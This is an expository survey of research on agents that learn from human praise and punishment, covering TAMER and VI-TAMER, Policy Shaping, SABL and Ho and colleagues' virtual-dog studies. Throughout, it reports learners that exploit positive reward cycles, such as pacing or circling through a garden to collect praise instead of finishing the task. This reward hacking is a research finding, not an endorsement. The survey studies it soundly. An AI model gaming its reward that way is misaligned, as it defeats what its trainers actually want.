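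This doesn't solve the problem for a learner whose only reward comes from a trainer. If all of the trainer's signals had the safe form, every policy would tie, as pacing and going home just did, with no reward at the door to break the tie. To teach anything, her signals have to favour some policies over others, so they can't come with this guarantee. She would have to take care not to create positive reward cycles, and Knox and Stone doubt that people can do this naturally.

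### Giving people's signals to a learner that looks ahead

The designers of earlier systems seem to have avoided the problem, without naming it, by discounting future reward heavily. Knox and Stone (2014) were the first to point out this pattern, in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. They collected the discount factors from all the earlier projects they knew of, asking the researchers where the publications didn't report them. When a programmer writes the reward function, γ is rarely below 0.9, but Cobot had used 0.7, Sophie 0.75, other projects 0.75 and 0.9, and TAMER 0. One project, on training a prosthetic arm, had used 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for 0.134 of its value.

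The first of the article's six experiments reused the feedback of the 19 Mountain Car trainers. Knox and Stone fitted a fixed model to each trainer's signals and let a reinforcement learner treat the model's output as reward, with discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. The learner had 400 time steps to reach the top. It eventually failed every time under all 19 models with γ = 1 and under 18 with γ = 0.99, while collecting more predicted praise than it had with γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the failing learners at γ = 1, and each repeated roughly the same circuit. Many learners had done well at first and got worse as they learned more about where the reward was.

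These trainers had been teaching a myopic agent, though, and might have taught a far-sighted one differently. To let people adapt, Knox and Stone built VI-TAMER, which learns from a trainer and plans ahead at the same time. One part is TAMER's model of the trainer's signals. The other is value iteration, a standard planning method, which takes the model's current predictions as reward and repeatedly recalculates the value of every state:

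V(s) ← max over a of [Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)]

A robot frog had to find water in a maze of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 steps, and each step lasted 0.8 seconds. VI-TAMER already had a model of how each move would change the frog's position, and it recalculated the values of all 30 squares about 40 times per step. It could therefore find a nearly optimal plan for whatever the trainer had taught it so far. If the frog failed to reach the water, the cause was its learned objective rather than poor planning.

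Forty-two people recruited online trained the frog with two keys, worth +1 and −1. A session ended when the frog had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. The article shows the success rates only as a chart, but its significance tests imply that all 10 trainers with γ = 0 got the frog to the water five times, as did 7 of 8 with γ = 0.7, 5 of 10 with γ = 0.9, and 1 of 7 with γ = 1.

The trainers adapted. At γ = 0 all of them gave more praise than punishment, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment than praise. One trainer at γ = 0.9 wrote that the reward key got little response and that only the punishment key worked. Within each group, the frogs that never reached the water had the trainers who were most generous with praise. This is the result one would expect from the corridor, though it would seem very odd to someone who thought of praise as a sign of good performance.

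After training, Knox and Stone searched the 42 fitted models of trainer feedback for loops with net positive reward and found at least one in 35 of them. Half of the trainers who had mostly punished the frog had still created one. Because the models also estimate feedback for moves the trainers rarely saw, some of these loops may not be ones that people rewarded in practice. Still, the result suggests that a trainer can be strict overall and still create such a loop. Later studies with virtual dogs also found people creating them.

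### Taking away the end

In the corridor, Fido gets no more praise once he goes home. Knox and Stone's other remedy was to make the task *continuing*, so that reaching the goal no longer cuts off future reward. When the frog reaches the water, it reappears at the start, and the learner counts the reward it receives from then on as a consequence of reaching the water. If Fido likewise goes from the house straight back to A, always stepping right earns +1 on every step, for a total of 10 at γ = 0.9, while pacing is still worth 2.1.

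A trainer's general preference for praise does no harm in a task that never ends. If the trainer adds the same positive amount, c, to every signal, every policy gains c/(1 − γ), and their order doesn't change. If the task ends after T steps, a policy gains only c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which grows the longer the learner puts off the end. Making the task continuing solves this problem only if the praise is fairly even, because a far-sighted learner will settle into whichever loop gives the most reward per step, and that has to be the loop through the goal.

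With 107 new trainers, the pattern from the first maze experiment disappeared. The frog reached the water five times for 14 of 20 trainers at γ = 0.9 and for 19 of 23 at γ = 0.99, the best result of any group. Even at γ = 1, which makes little sense in a task without an end, 12 of 23 succeeded. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013), which first reported this experiment, describes VI-TAMER as the first algorithm to learn successfully from people's signals while giving substantial weight to the distant future.

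Knox and Stone then tested what the successful frogs had learned besides the route. They started each frog from ten different squares off the shortest path and gave it 100 steps each time to find the water. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 successful frogs reached it from all ten squares, and success was less common at lower discount factors. Then they blocked the shortest path two squares from the water. Nine of the 19 found another way round, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at γ = 0 or 0.7.

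When its usual path is blocked, a frog that has learned that the water is valuable can plan a new route, while one that has only learned which way to turn on each square cannot. The evidence for this is suggestive, since frogs with different discount factors may have explored different parts of the maze during training, and more than half of the best group failed the harder test. Whether a frog learns that the water is valuable also depends on what the trainer rewards. Many participants described rewarding each correct move, but a trainer who sends +1 for every move on the route and −1 for every other move teaches the frog the route without teaching it that the water is the goal.

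### Why the problem came back

VI-TAMER can recalculate the value of every state many times a second because its task has only 30 states. Most practical tasks have far more. In large tasks, learners spend most of their updates on states they have just visited or could soon reach, which Knox and Stone call *local bias*. Q-learning does this, as does the kind of search that made computers strong at Go.

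aVI-TAMER, a variant built to test the effect of local bias, plans by simulating sequences of up to 40 moves from the frog's current position. All 59 trainers in this experiment had a frog with γ = 0.99. In the continuing maze, frogs that planned over every square took 93 steps on average to first reach the water, while frogs with local bias took 272. Frogs with local bias were also far less likely to reach the water ten times within 450 steps, and making the task continuing no longer clearly improved their overall performance.

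Knox and Stone's explanation again starts from people's preference for giving praise. Every estimate begins at 0. When most signals are positive, an update usually raises an estimate, so the squares near the frog, which get the most updates, end up with higher estimates than distant squares, which get few. The frog therefore stays nearby, and those squares get still more updates. The trainer can't praise any move close to the water, because the frog never goes there. Maps of the learned values fit this account, since many distant squares still had their starting value of 0. The planner with local bias also made far fewer updates per step (a median of 589, against 4,800), but Knox and Stone argue that four times as many would have deepened its search by less than one move.

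One possible fix is to start with high estimates, which make unvisited squares attractive. In their 2013 paper, Knox and Stone ruled this out for complex tasks because the frog would explore everywhere regardless of its trainer, who would conclude that it wasn't responding. By 2014 they thought that starting from a realistic guess at the average signal might work, but they hadn't tried it.

Their remaining two experiments complicate these findings. When they repeated the Mountain Car analysis as a continuing task, using the same 19 models and a learner with local bias, the car did better than in the version with an end at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards. At 0.99 it took 153 fewer steps per attempt. But performance was still poor above 0.9. The best discount factor was 0.7, but its small advantage over 0 was not statistically significant.

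The last experiment, with another 59 trainers, added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the water was. In the original maze, a trainer could succeed by punishing every move, because the frog would hurry to the water to end the punishment. With a pit nearby, the same treatment teaches the frog to jump into the pit. Planning over every square in a continuing task again gave the best results. When the task had an end, however, frogs with local bias reached the water ten times more often than frogs that planned well, probably because a poor planner is less likely to find loops that accumulate positive reward.

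### What short sight gives up

Knox and Stone recommend a myopic learner (γ = 0) for practical use, since local bias is hard to avoid in any task of realistic size. Expected future praise can't draw such a learner into a loop. The evidence supports this advice, but it covers only two simple tasks and one kind of interface.

Myopic learning avoids positive reward cycles, but Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) say that it forces the trainer to micromanage, because the learner can't work out the intermediate steps for itself. The learner is also unlikely to become much better than its trainer. The Tetris trainers stopped when they had nothing more to teach, and their agents stopped improving. A learner that had worked out what the trainer was trying to achieve could find better ways to achieve it, which is why Knox and Stone think the greatest future gains lie with learners that look ahead. Unlike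 TAMER, some recent deep-learning systems treat live human ratings as reward.

The experiments varied what the learner maximised, but trainers weren't asked what they meant by their signals. Success at γ = 0 is consistent with trainers judging each action, but a learner that treats feedback as evidence about the correct action would also avoid the loops. In 2012, Knox and Stone had written that if a discount factor of 0 turned out to be ideal for learning from people, the field might have to stop calling these signals "human reward".

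## SABL and Policy Shaping: feedback and silence as evidence

*Policy Shaping* (2013), by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, treats "right" or "wrong" as a label on the action rather than as reward. The label indicates whether the trainer thinks the action is the best one in that state, and it may be mistaken. Their algorithm, Advise, is an action-signalling learner that uses all the labels so far to estimate how likely each action is to be correct.

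### Counting labels

Advise assumes that the trainer knows the correct action and that each label is accurate with a fixed probability C, the trainer's *consistency*. Suppose C is 0.8. A "right" is then four times as likely after a correct action as after an incorrect one, so it multiplies the odds that the action is correct by 4, and a "wrong" divides them by 4. Only the difference between the two counts matters. If we call that difference Δ and start from even odds,

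P(action is correct) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

When Δ is 2, the odds are 16 to 1 and the probability is 0.94. When C is 0.5, the labels are no better than coin tosses, so the probability never changes. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) points out that a trainer who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, provided the learner knows the trainer is always wrong.

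This formula applies to each action separately. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assume that only one action per state is correct, so a label on one action also affects the others. Each action's probability is then proportional to (C / (1 − C))^Δ. If Fido has received two more "right"s than "wrong"s for going right on B, and one more "wrong" than "right" for going left, the odds in favour of going right are 16 × 4, or 64 to 1.

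The learner also gets ordinary reward from its task, such as points in a game. It uses Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a probability distribution for each action value instead of a single estimate. From these distributions it calculates how likely each action is to be the best. Advise multiplies this probability by the one from the labels and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose Fido's own experience gives "right" a probability of 0.3, and his trainer's labels give it 0.94. The products are 0.3 × 0.94 for right and 0.7 × 0.06 for left, so the combined probability of "right" is about 0.87. With enough experience favoring left, Fido could still choose left despite her labels.

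A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that counting labels still converts them to values. Δ is a number, but the algorithm uses it differently from reward. It never passes the count back to earlier states, and ten unanimous "right" labels make it more confident than one does, whereas the average of ten +1s is still +1.

### Tests with simulated and human trainers

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program as the trainer. They compared it with several other methods, including reward shaping, which added each label to the game's reward as a bonus or penalty. The scores below show how much each method gained over a learner with no trainer, as a fraction of the maximum possible reward over 300 games:

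| Simulated trainer | Pac-Man: Advise | Pac-Man: reward shaping | Frogger: Advise | Frogger: reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every action, always correctly | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Labels every action, correctly 55% of the time | −0.01 | −0.47 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Labels 10% of actions, always correctly | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Labels half of actions, correctly 80% of the time | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

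Reward shaping produced the familiar loops. In Pac-Man, the learner stepped back and forth between two squares until the ghost came near. In Frogger, it could get stuck forever if a label was worth more than 1 point, so the researchers kept the value at 1. Labels then had little influence, because winning the game earned 500 points.

The comparison favours Advise in two ways. The simulated trainer made mistakes in the way the algorithm assumes, and Advise had the true value of C, while the researchers tuned the other methods only for a perfect trainer. When they set C to 0.55 for a trainer whose real consistency was 0.8, Advise learned little faster than with no trainer. Setting C to 1 sped up learning in these games, but it is risky because one mistaken "wrong" then rules out the correct action. *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple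 Feedback* (2019) extends Advise to estimate each trainer's consistency during learning. Advise also needs a separate count for every action in every state, which is impractical when states rarely repeat. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, replace the counts with a neural network that generalises across states, though they tested it only in simulation.

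Cederborg and colleagues later tried Policy Shaping with 26 human teachers. The teachers watched videos of Pac-Man games on two boards and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The researchers then used each person's labels, with C set to 0.7, to guide new Q-learning agents through 1,000 games. All the agents eventually mastered the boards, so the useful measure is their average score along the way:

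| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| Human teachers | 462 | 413 |

Cederborg and colleagues had expected the simulated trainer to do better. But it had only one winning strategy and marked other winning moves as bad, while people seem to have accepted several good strategies. Its feedback was in effect based on the assumption that each state has just one correct action.

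The teachers said nothing about 30% of the actions. The original algorithm ignores silence, but agents learned faster when the researchers counted it as "good". This held even when the researchers had told teachers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. But the moves in the videos were much better than random ones, and labelling every move "good" also worked better than labelling every move "bad", so the faster learning doesn't show that teachers meant "good" by their silence. A learner needs some evidence about a particular teacher to work out what that teacher's silence means.

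### What silence can tell a learner

A learner that treats feedback as numbers would naturally count silence as 0, but Loftin, Peng and colleagues explain in *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014) why this is ambiguous. The learner could keep the same action because 0 is better than −1, or try another because that might earn +1. If the learner averages its signals, silence lowers its estimate of an action that has earned praise and raises its estimate of one that has earned punishment, whatever the trainer meant.

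The same team's algorithm, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), interprets silence according to the trainer's habits. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) describes a model in which the trainer first judges whether the action matches her target policy, and misjudges it with probability ε. She then stays silent with probability μ⁺ if she thinks the action was correct, and μ⁻ if she thinks it was incorrect.

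| Response | Probability if the action is correct | Probability if it is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ |

Dividing the middle column by the right-hand one gives the factor by which a response should change the learner's odds that an action is correct. If a trainer never misjudges an action and stays silent after 90% of correct actions and 20% of incorrect ones, each silence multiplies those odds by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. If Fido starts undecided on B and his trainer says nothing when he goes right, the probability that right is correct rises to 0.82, and a second silence raises it to 0.95.

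Now suppose the trainer mainly praises, and is silent after 20% of correct actions and 90% of incorrect ones. Each silence divides the odds that the action is correct by 4.5, and after two silences the probability is 0.05. If she is equally likely to be silent after correct and incorrect actions, silence contains no information and Fido should ignore it.

A trainer's mistakes weaken the evidence. If the trainer in the first example misjudges one action in ten, silence multiplies the odds by about 3.1 instead of 4.5. Explicit praise multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The factor 1 − μ⁺ cancels, so how often she stays silent affects only how her silence should be interpreted.

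SABL has to know μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance. Its extension, I-SABL (inferring SABL), works them out during training. If explicit feedback has already settled which action is correct in some situations, the learner can check how often the trainer was silent there after correct and incorrect actions, and use the answer to interpret her silences elsewhere. In practice it starts from a guess at the target policy, weighs every possible pair of μ values by how well it explains the feedback under that policy, revises the policy, and repeats until nothing changes. At each revision it chooses, for each situation, the action with the highest

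α × (praises − punishments) + β × silences

The first term is essentially the count that Advise uses. The weight β is positive if the trainer seems to stay silent mainly after correct actions, and negative if mainly after mistakes.

### Different trainers, different silences

Loftin and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to chase rats from a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers classified each training session by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions, and whether the trainer responded to more than half of the incorrect ones.

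In the first two studies, 105 volunteers, many of them from online dog-training groups, completed at least one session. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk later did the same task, with a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow as the learner:

| Strategy | Volunteers' sessions | Paid workers' sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to correct and incorrect actions | 93 | 446 |
| Respond mainly to correct actions | 125 | 59 |
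| Respond mainly to incorrect actions | 6 | 4 |
| Rarely respond | 3 | 10 |

In 55% of the volunteers' sessions, the trainer relied mainly on praise, so silence usually followed a mistake. This was true of only 11% of the paid workers' sessions. Much of the difference probably comes from recruitment, since many dog trainers learn to reward good behaviour and ignore the rest, and in the first study people with more dog-training experience were more likely to do this. The workers also earned a bonus if the learner reached 90% accuracy, which may have encouraged them to respond to everything. The learner's appearance made no significant difference.

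People were fairly accurate when they did respond. Loftin and colleagues estimate that 8.5% of the volunteers' explicit signals were wrong, compared with 3.4% of the signals from workers training the dog or the robot. One participant reported hitting the wrong buttons at first.

### How much faster did the dogs learn?

The first volunteer study compared SABL with two learners that treated the trainer's signals as numbers and averaged them. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as 0, as Cobot did. SABL learned the correct response to all 12 positions in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for the learner that ignored silence and 19% for the other. It also took significantly fewer actions to learn them.

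SABL's use of silence can't explain this result, because the researchers had set μ⁺ equal to μ⁻, which makes SABL ignore silence too. Positive reward cycles can't explain it either, because the dog's choice didn't affect where the next rat appeared. The learners also handled repeated key presses differently, which may partly explain the result. SABL kept only the last signal for each rat, so a trainer could correct a mistake at once, whereas the numerical learners added all the presses together. The study doesn't separate this difference from the effect of treating feedback as evidence.

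The second study is a better test of whether silence is useful evidence, because it compared SABL with I-SABL. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. Both reached 75% accuracy about equally quickly, which may be because I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can interpret silence. Nearly all these trainers had experience with dogs and relied heavily on praise, so SABL, which ignores silence, missed much of what they conveyed.

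Simulations show more clearly how much a learner can gain by interpreting silence. Loftin and colleagues put a learner in a grid of 225 squares and had it consider 192 possible target policies, each the best way to reach some goal while avoiding certain obstacles. Evidence from one square could therefore count for or against a whole route. With a simulated trainer who mainly praised, I-SABL identified the right policy after 69 steps on average, compared with 153 for SABL ignoring silence. With one who mainly punished, the averages were 76 and 191. When the trainer responded to nearly everything, the two were about equal, so trying to infer the strategy did little harm. When SABL assumed the opposite of the trainer's actual strategy, it did far worse than when it ignored silence, and it failed to learn the policy in most runs.

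These simulated trainers kept to one strategy, but in about 15% of sessions in the first study, the human trainer's strategy changed between the first half and the second. One participant began by rewarding every correct response and ignoring mistakes, then rewarded only some correct responses, at random, so silence gradually stopped indicating a mistake.

Peng, Loftin and colleagues saw more of this in *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, where 30 Mechanical Turk workers taught a virtual dog commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". The dog took many steps per command and often went the right way unprompted. In about four-fifths of sessions, people rarely responded to correct or incorrect steps. In 90% of the cases where someone went from punishing mistakes to giving almost no feedback, the dog had already carried out the command. Peng and colleagues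 suggest these people had stopped teaching and were testing the dog. A learner that assumes one strategy throughout could misinterpret such a trainer's silence.

### A verdict that stays the same

MacGlashan and colleagues point out that SABL and Policy Shaping both assume that, apart from mistakes, the trainer's judgment of an action stays the same as the learner improves. Allowing μ⁺ and μ⁻ to change over time would not remove this more basic assumption.

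Suppose Fido's trainer calls a clumsy detour "right" five times because he used to run the wrong way. Once he can do better, she starts calling it "wrong". After the five "right"s, Advise with C = 0.8 puts the odds that the detour is correct at 1,024 to 1, and it takes five "wrong"s to bring them back to even. Advise treats those "wrong"s as the trainer's errors, when in fact she has raised her standard. Cederborg and colleagues' test couldn't reveal this problem because their teachers judged recorded games and never saw a pupil improve. MacGlashan and colleagues later found that people's verdicts do depend on how the learner has been behaving.

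## Training virtual dogs: reinforcement or communication?

SABL and Policy Shaping assume that trainers use "good" and "bad" to label actions as right or wrong. In 2019, Ho and colleagues ran three sets of experiments, most of them with virtual dogs, to find out whether people really do this. They compared two hypotheses. Under the *reinforcement* hypothesis, people give rewards and punishments as incentives to a learner that tries to collect as much reward as it can. Under the *communication* hypothesis, people give them as signals to a learner that tries to work out what its trainer has in mind.

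### A garden with a loop in it

The dog lives on nine tiles, and starts on the one at the bottom left:

| Path | Path | House |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Garden | Garden |
| Start (path) | Garden | Garden |

The trainer wants the virtual dog to walk along the path into the house and stay out of the garden. The correct route takes four steps: up, up, right, right.

Suppose she sends +1 for every correct step and −1 for every incorrect one. No loop in Fido's corridor would produce a net gain, but a loop through the garden does. The dog steps up twice, right, down into the garden, down again, and left onto the starting tile. Both steps down are incorrect, but the step left is correct because a dog in the garden should leave it. Each lap therefore has four correct steps and two incorrect ones, for a net gain of 2. With γ = 0.9, circling forever is worth about 4.1, compared with about 3.4 for walking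 straight home. With γ = 0.8, walking home is worth more, 3.0 against 2.5.

A reward-maximising learner that gives enough weight to future rewards will therefore circle, while an action-signalling learner will go home. This difference lets Ho and colleagues draw conclusions about the trainer. A trainer who is designing incentives should avoid positive reward cycles, or at least remove them once the dog starts to exploit them, but one who is labelling actions has no reason to do either. If people create these cycles and leave them in place, that is evidence against the reinforcement hypothesis.

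### Twenty-four dogs, one step each

In the first experiment, 39 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk helped train a "school" of 24 dogs. Each dog had its own colour and took a single step, and together they covered every possible move. After each step, the trainer set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (1), with scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (0.5) in between.

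The researchers could then calculate the total reward for any route. The six-step loop totalled +1.20 on average. They also calculated the best policy for a learner with γ = 0.99 under each person's feedback, and for 38 of the 39 people this policy led the dog round a loop.

These sums make sense only if a scolding cancels out praise, and a trainer might not see it that way. So Ho and colleagues also asked people which sequences of feedback a dog would prefer to no feedback at all. Thirty-five of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises, the mixture the loop provides. For a shock followed by a biscuit, 16 thought the dog would prefer it to nothing, 16 thought the opposite, and seven saw no difference. The researchers then used these answers to decide which loops through the garden were rewarding overall. They counted pacing along the path as rewarding if the steps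 in both directions earned positive feedback. By this test, 36 of the 39 had created at least one positive reward cycle.

Another 80 people did the same task to test whether mixing physical and verbal feedback had confused matters, since people might think of biscuits and shocks as incentives but of praise and scolding as messages. Each person used one of two new scales. The physical scale had a shock, a tap, a rub and a biscuit, and the verbal scale had two strengths of scolding and two of praise. Thirty-six of the 40 people using the physical scale created a profitable loop, as did 35 of the 40 using the verbal one. The size of the feedback didn't differ significantly between the two groups either.

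All this makes it hard to believe that people were designing incentives for a far-sighted dog. The evidence that they were labelling correct actions is weaker. When the researchers grouped the original 39 people by the similarity of their feedback, they found two large clusters and some small ones. The 15 people in one cluster rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the communication hypothesis predicts. The 16 in the other rewarded any step onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction, which neither hypothesis had predicted. All but five of the 16 had mentioned the house when asked beforehand what the dog should learn, so most of them had understood the task. In their 2015 analysis of the same data, Ho and colleagues measured similarity differently and got two clusters of 17, so the exact sizes don't mean much. They also noted that only one person's feedback would have suited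 a reward-maximising dog.

The people in the second cluster may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" before the rest, or they may have expected the dog to think in terms of kinds of tile rather than single steps. Either would be communication, but not the kind in the action-signalling model. If a trainer praises a dog equally for stepping forwards and backwards from the same tile, an action-signalling learner can't tell which step is correct. With the two new scales, 55 of the 80 people gave positive feedback for moving in both directions between at least one pair of path tiles.

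### A dog that gets better

Real trainers see the same dog many times and may reduce their rewards as it learns. The second set of experiments tested this with a single dog whose behaviour followed a script. Over several "game days" it went from moving at random to walking straight home, whatever the trainer did. On a later day it walked the six-step loop, so that the researchers could see what feedback people would now give. The trainers believed that the dog was responding to them. Their daily ratings of its ability closely tracked its true chance of choosing correctly, with an average correlation of 0.95.

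| What people saw | Trainers | Average value of the loop | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dogs, one step each | 39 | +1.20 | 0.83 to 1.61 |
| One dog, after two perfect days | 37 | +0.67 | 0.31 to 1.06 |
| One dog, after seven perfect days | 41 | +0.19 | −0.17 to 0.55 |

Rewards for the first three steps of the route fell from day to day but were still clearly positive at the end of both experiments. After seven perfect days, the average value of the loop was no longer distinguishable from zero.

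Ho and colleagues count the remaining rewards as further support for communication. They argue that a trainer who wanted to remove the loop could have done so much sooner, and that other loops may still have been profitable. But by their own formal definition, a loop is only a problem if it earns more reward than going home, and a loop whose rewards add up to about zero does not. By day 12 the average trainer's incentives no longer favoured this loop, although nobody had seen the dog exploit it. The gradual decline also doesn't fit the simplest form of the action-signalling model, since a correct step is as correct on day 11 as on day 3. It looks more like the policy-dependent feedback that MacGlashan and colleagues describe, in which praise fades as good behaviour becomes normal.

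### Dogs that learn from what people send

The third set of experiments let the dog learn. In each of three studies, 180 people each trained one of six learners for ten game days. A day ended when the dog reached the house or had taken ten steps. Five buttons replaced the slider.

Four of the learners maximised reward. Two used Q-learning, a *model-free* method that learns by trial and error what each action is worth. The other two were *model-based*: they had a model of how each step would change their position, so they could plan a whole route as soon as the trainer's feedback changed. Within each pair, one learner started with neutral expectations and the other with optimistic ones, which led it to try whatever it hadn't yet tried.

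The remaining two were action-signalling learners. When the trainer sends a signal f, these learners multiply the odds that the action was correct by e^(2f). A biscuit multiplies the odds by 7.4 and praise by 2.7, while giving no feedback leaves them unchanged. One learner initially treated all 2,592 possible policies as equally likely. The other considered only the 398 policies that would make sense if each tile were good, bad or neutral in itself.

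Ho and colleagues used simulated trainers to check whether anyone could have taught all six learners in the time available. One strategy gave a large reward for entering the house and moderate punishments for entering the garden or walking backwards. All six learners eventually learned the task from it. The other strategy praised every correct step and punished all others, and it worked mainly for the action-signalling learners.

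The human trainers' results were similar to those of the second strategy. In the first study, where the dog chose a random action one time in five, people taught every type of learner to stay on the path, but only the action-signalling learners consistently went into the house. The reward-maximising dogs kept walking up and down the path collecting praise. The same difference appeared in the second study, where the dog never acted at random, and in the third, where the learner was a muddy four-year-old called Alex who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet.

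Among the reward-maximising learners, people had less success training the model-based ones than the model-free ones in all three studies, and less success training the optimistic ones than the neutral ones in both dog studies. Model-based and optimistic learners are generally better at finding the most rewarding policy, so they were more likely to find the loop and less likely to end up doing what their trainers wanted.

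Trainers did not cut the rewards that these dogs were exploiting. Their praise for the first three steps fell no faster for reward-maximising learners than for the others. In the first study, trainers even praised model-based learners more for these steps than model-free ones. In the second study, they gave reward-maximising dogs larger rewards for the steps nearest the house.

### How much do the loops prove?

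A trainer who thinks of feedback as an incentive can still create a positive reward cycle by accident. The engineers who rewarded a robot footballer for touching the ball certainly meant the reward as an incentive, and they created a cycle anyway. Ho and colleagues call these cycles a common mistake among people who understand reinforcement learning. So the first experiment can't distinguish a trainer who is sending messages from one who is bad at designing incentives.

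The third set of experiments partly answers this objection, because its trainers could see the dog turn back. But they saw at most 100 steps, and a dog that turns round just before the door looks much like a dog that hasn't understood. A trainer who believed in incentives might conclude that the incentive was too small and offer more for the last few steps, as people did in the second study. She would recognise the praise itself as the problem only if she realised that the dog was stepping back in order to step forward again. Knox and Stone's frog trainers did change their methods when praise failed, and most trainers of the most far-sighted frogs ended up punishing more than they praised. The dog studies tested only whether the rewards for correct steps changed. Trainers may also have punished wrong steps more, though evidently not enough to break the loops.

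In the simulations, the strategy based on incentives also taught the action-signalling learners, probably because punishing every wrong step on the path leaves only the right one. So a person who gets an action-signalling dog into the house could be following either strategy. The evidence against the reinforcement hypothesis comes from the failures with the other four learners, but those failures don't show which alternative is true. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that other strategies are possible and that people may mix the two. They also point out that a biscuit is not an arbitrary sign. Nobody would expect a dog to learn that shocks mean "correct", so the message seems to depend partly on the biscuit being pleasant.

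The virtual dogs also had no wishes of their own. They never got tired and had no interest in the house. A real dog might dislike unnecessary walking, and if each step took 0.2 off its reward, six steps would cancel the 1.20 that the average trainer gave for the loop. People were asked whether a dog would like the feedback, not whether it would walk in circles to get it, so their answers don't settle this.

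The participants were all online workers who taught on the same nine-tile map. The pattern appeared with both dogs and a child as the learner, and with both biscuits and words as feedback, so it is unlikely to depend on the cover story. But the experiments don't show how people would teach a longer task, or a learner they had to live with. Another possibility is that people do think of the dog as collecting rewards but assume it looks only one step ahead, in which case praising every correct step would give it the right incentives.

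### Why it might pay to treat praise as a message

Ho and colleagues had already argued in *Social is special* (2017) that communication is usually the better way to teach. They start from the puzzle that people constantly reward and punish each other, and it seems to work, yet biologists who expected to find other animals doing the same found surprisingly few cases. Psychologists in the 1950s and 1960s also tried to use operant conditioning to explain how children learn social behaviour, but mostly moved on to other explanations.

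Their explanation is that incentives are a laborious way to teach a sequence of actions. To train a pigeon to peck a button, a trainer can give it food for approaching the button, then for touching it, then for pecking it. But unless she also punishes retreats, the pigeon can keep earning food by backing away and approaching again. The longer the task, the more of these positive reward cycles she has to anticipate. The pigeon also has to guess which of its recent movements earned the food.

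A learner that treats feedback as information about value can learn much more from each signal. Ho and colleagues describe a toddler who climbs onto a chair next to a kitchen counter with a shiny knife on it. His mother scolds him. If he asks himself why, he can work out that the chair leads to the counter and the counter to the knife, and that she probably also objects to his climbing onto the counter and reaching for the knife, though he has done neither. A learner may also find out about alternatives this way. If a teacher praises only the best action, praise for one action means that none of the others is better.

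The learner may even adopt the teacher's goals. A father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys might hope she comes to enjoy sharing for its own sake. Ho and colleagues call this *reward update*, because it changes what the child finds rewarding and not just her beliefs about how to get rewards. Standard reinforcement learning has no equivalent, since it takes the reward function as given.

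But to gain these advantages, the learner has to reason about someone else's mind. It must first decide whether a pleasant or unpleasant experience is feedback. For example, when classmates laugh at a boy for passing gas, they probably don't mean to encourage him to do it again. Then the learner has to work out what the teacher wants and believes. Humans are unusually good at this, which might explain why they use praise and punishment so much more than other animals do.

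The evidence that children learn from praise in this way is indirect and comes mostly from studies of imitation. For example, 18-month-olds who watch an adult try and fail to do something will do what the adult intended, even though they have never seen it done. Children also copy an action more closely if the adult signals that she is teaching them. Ho and colleagues admit that hardly anyone has tested whether children use the same abilities to learn from rewards and punishments. The dog experiments don't fill this gap, because they studied how people teach, with algorithms as the pupils.

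Some evidence about human pupils comes from research on what psychologists call the praise and criticism paradox, which Ho and colleagues discuss in their 2019 paper. People take praise as good news and criticism as bad when they think a teacher doesn't know how able they are, but the pattern reverses when they think the teacher does know. The reversal makes sense because praise for an easy task suggests that the teacher expected little. A reward-maximising learner couldn't draw this conclusion, and neither could the action-signalling learner in the dog experiments, which doesn't model what its trainer thinks it can do.

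### Punishment that costs nothing

A punishment has to hurt if it works as an incentive, but a harmless one might teach just as well if it works as a message. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea in four experiments. People expected harmless but communicative punishments to be as effective as harmful ones, and in some situations they preferred the harmless ones. They readily looked for the message behind a punishment, and they expected the offender to learn more when that message was easy to work out.

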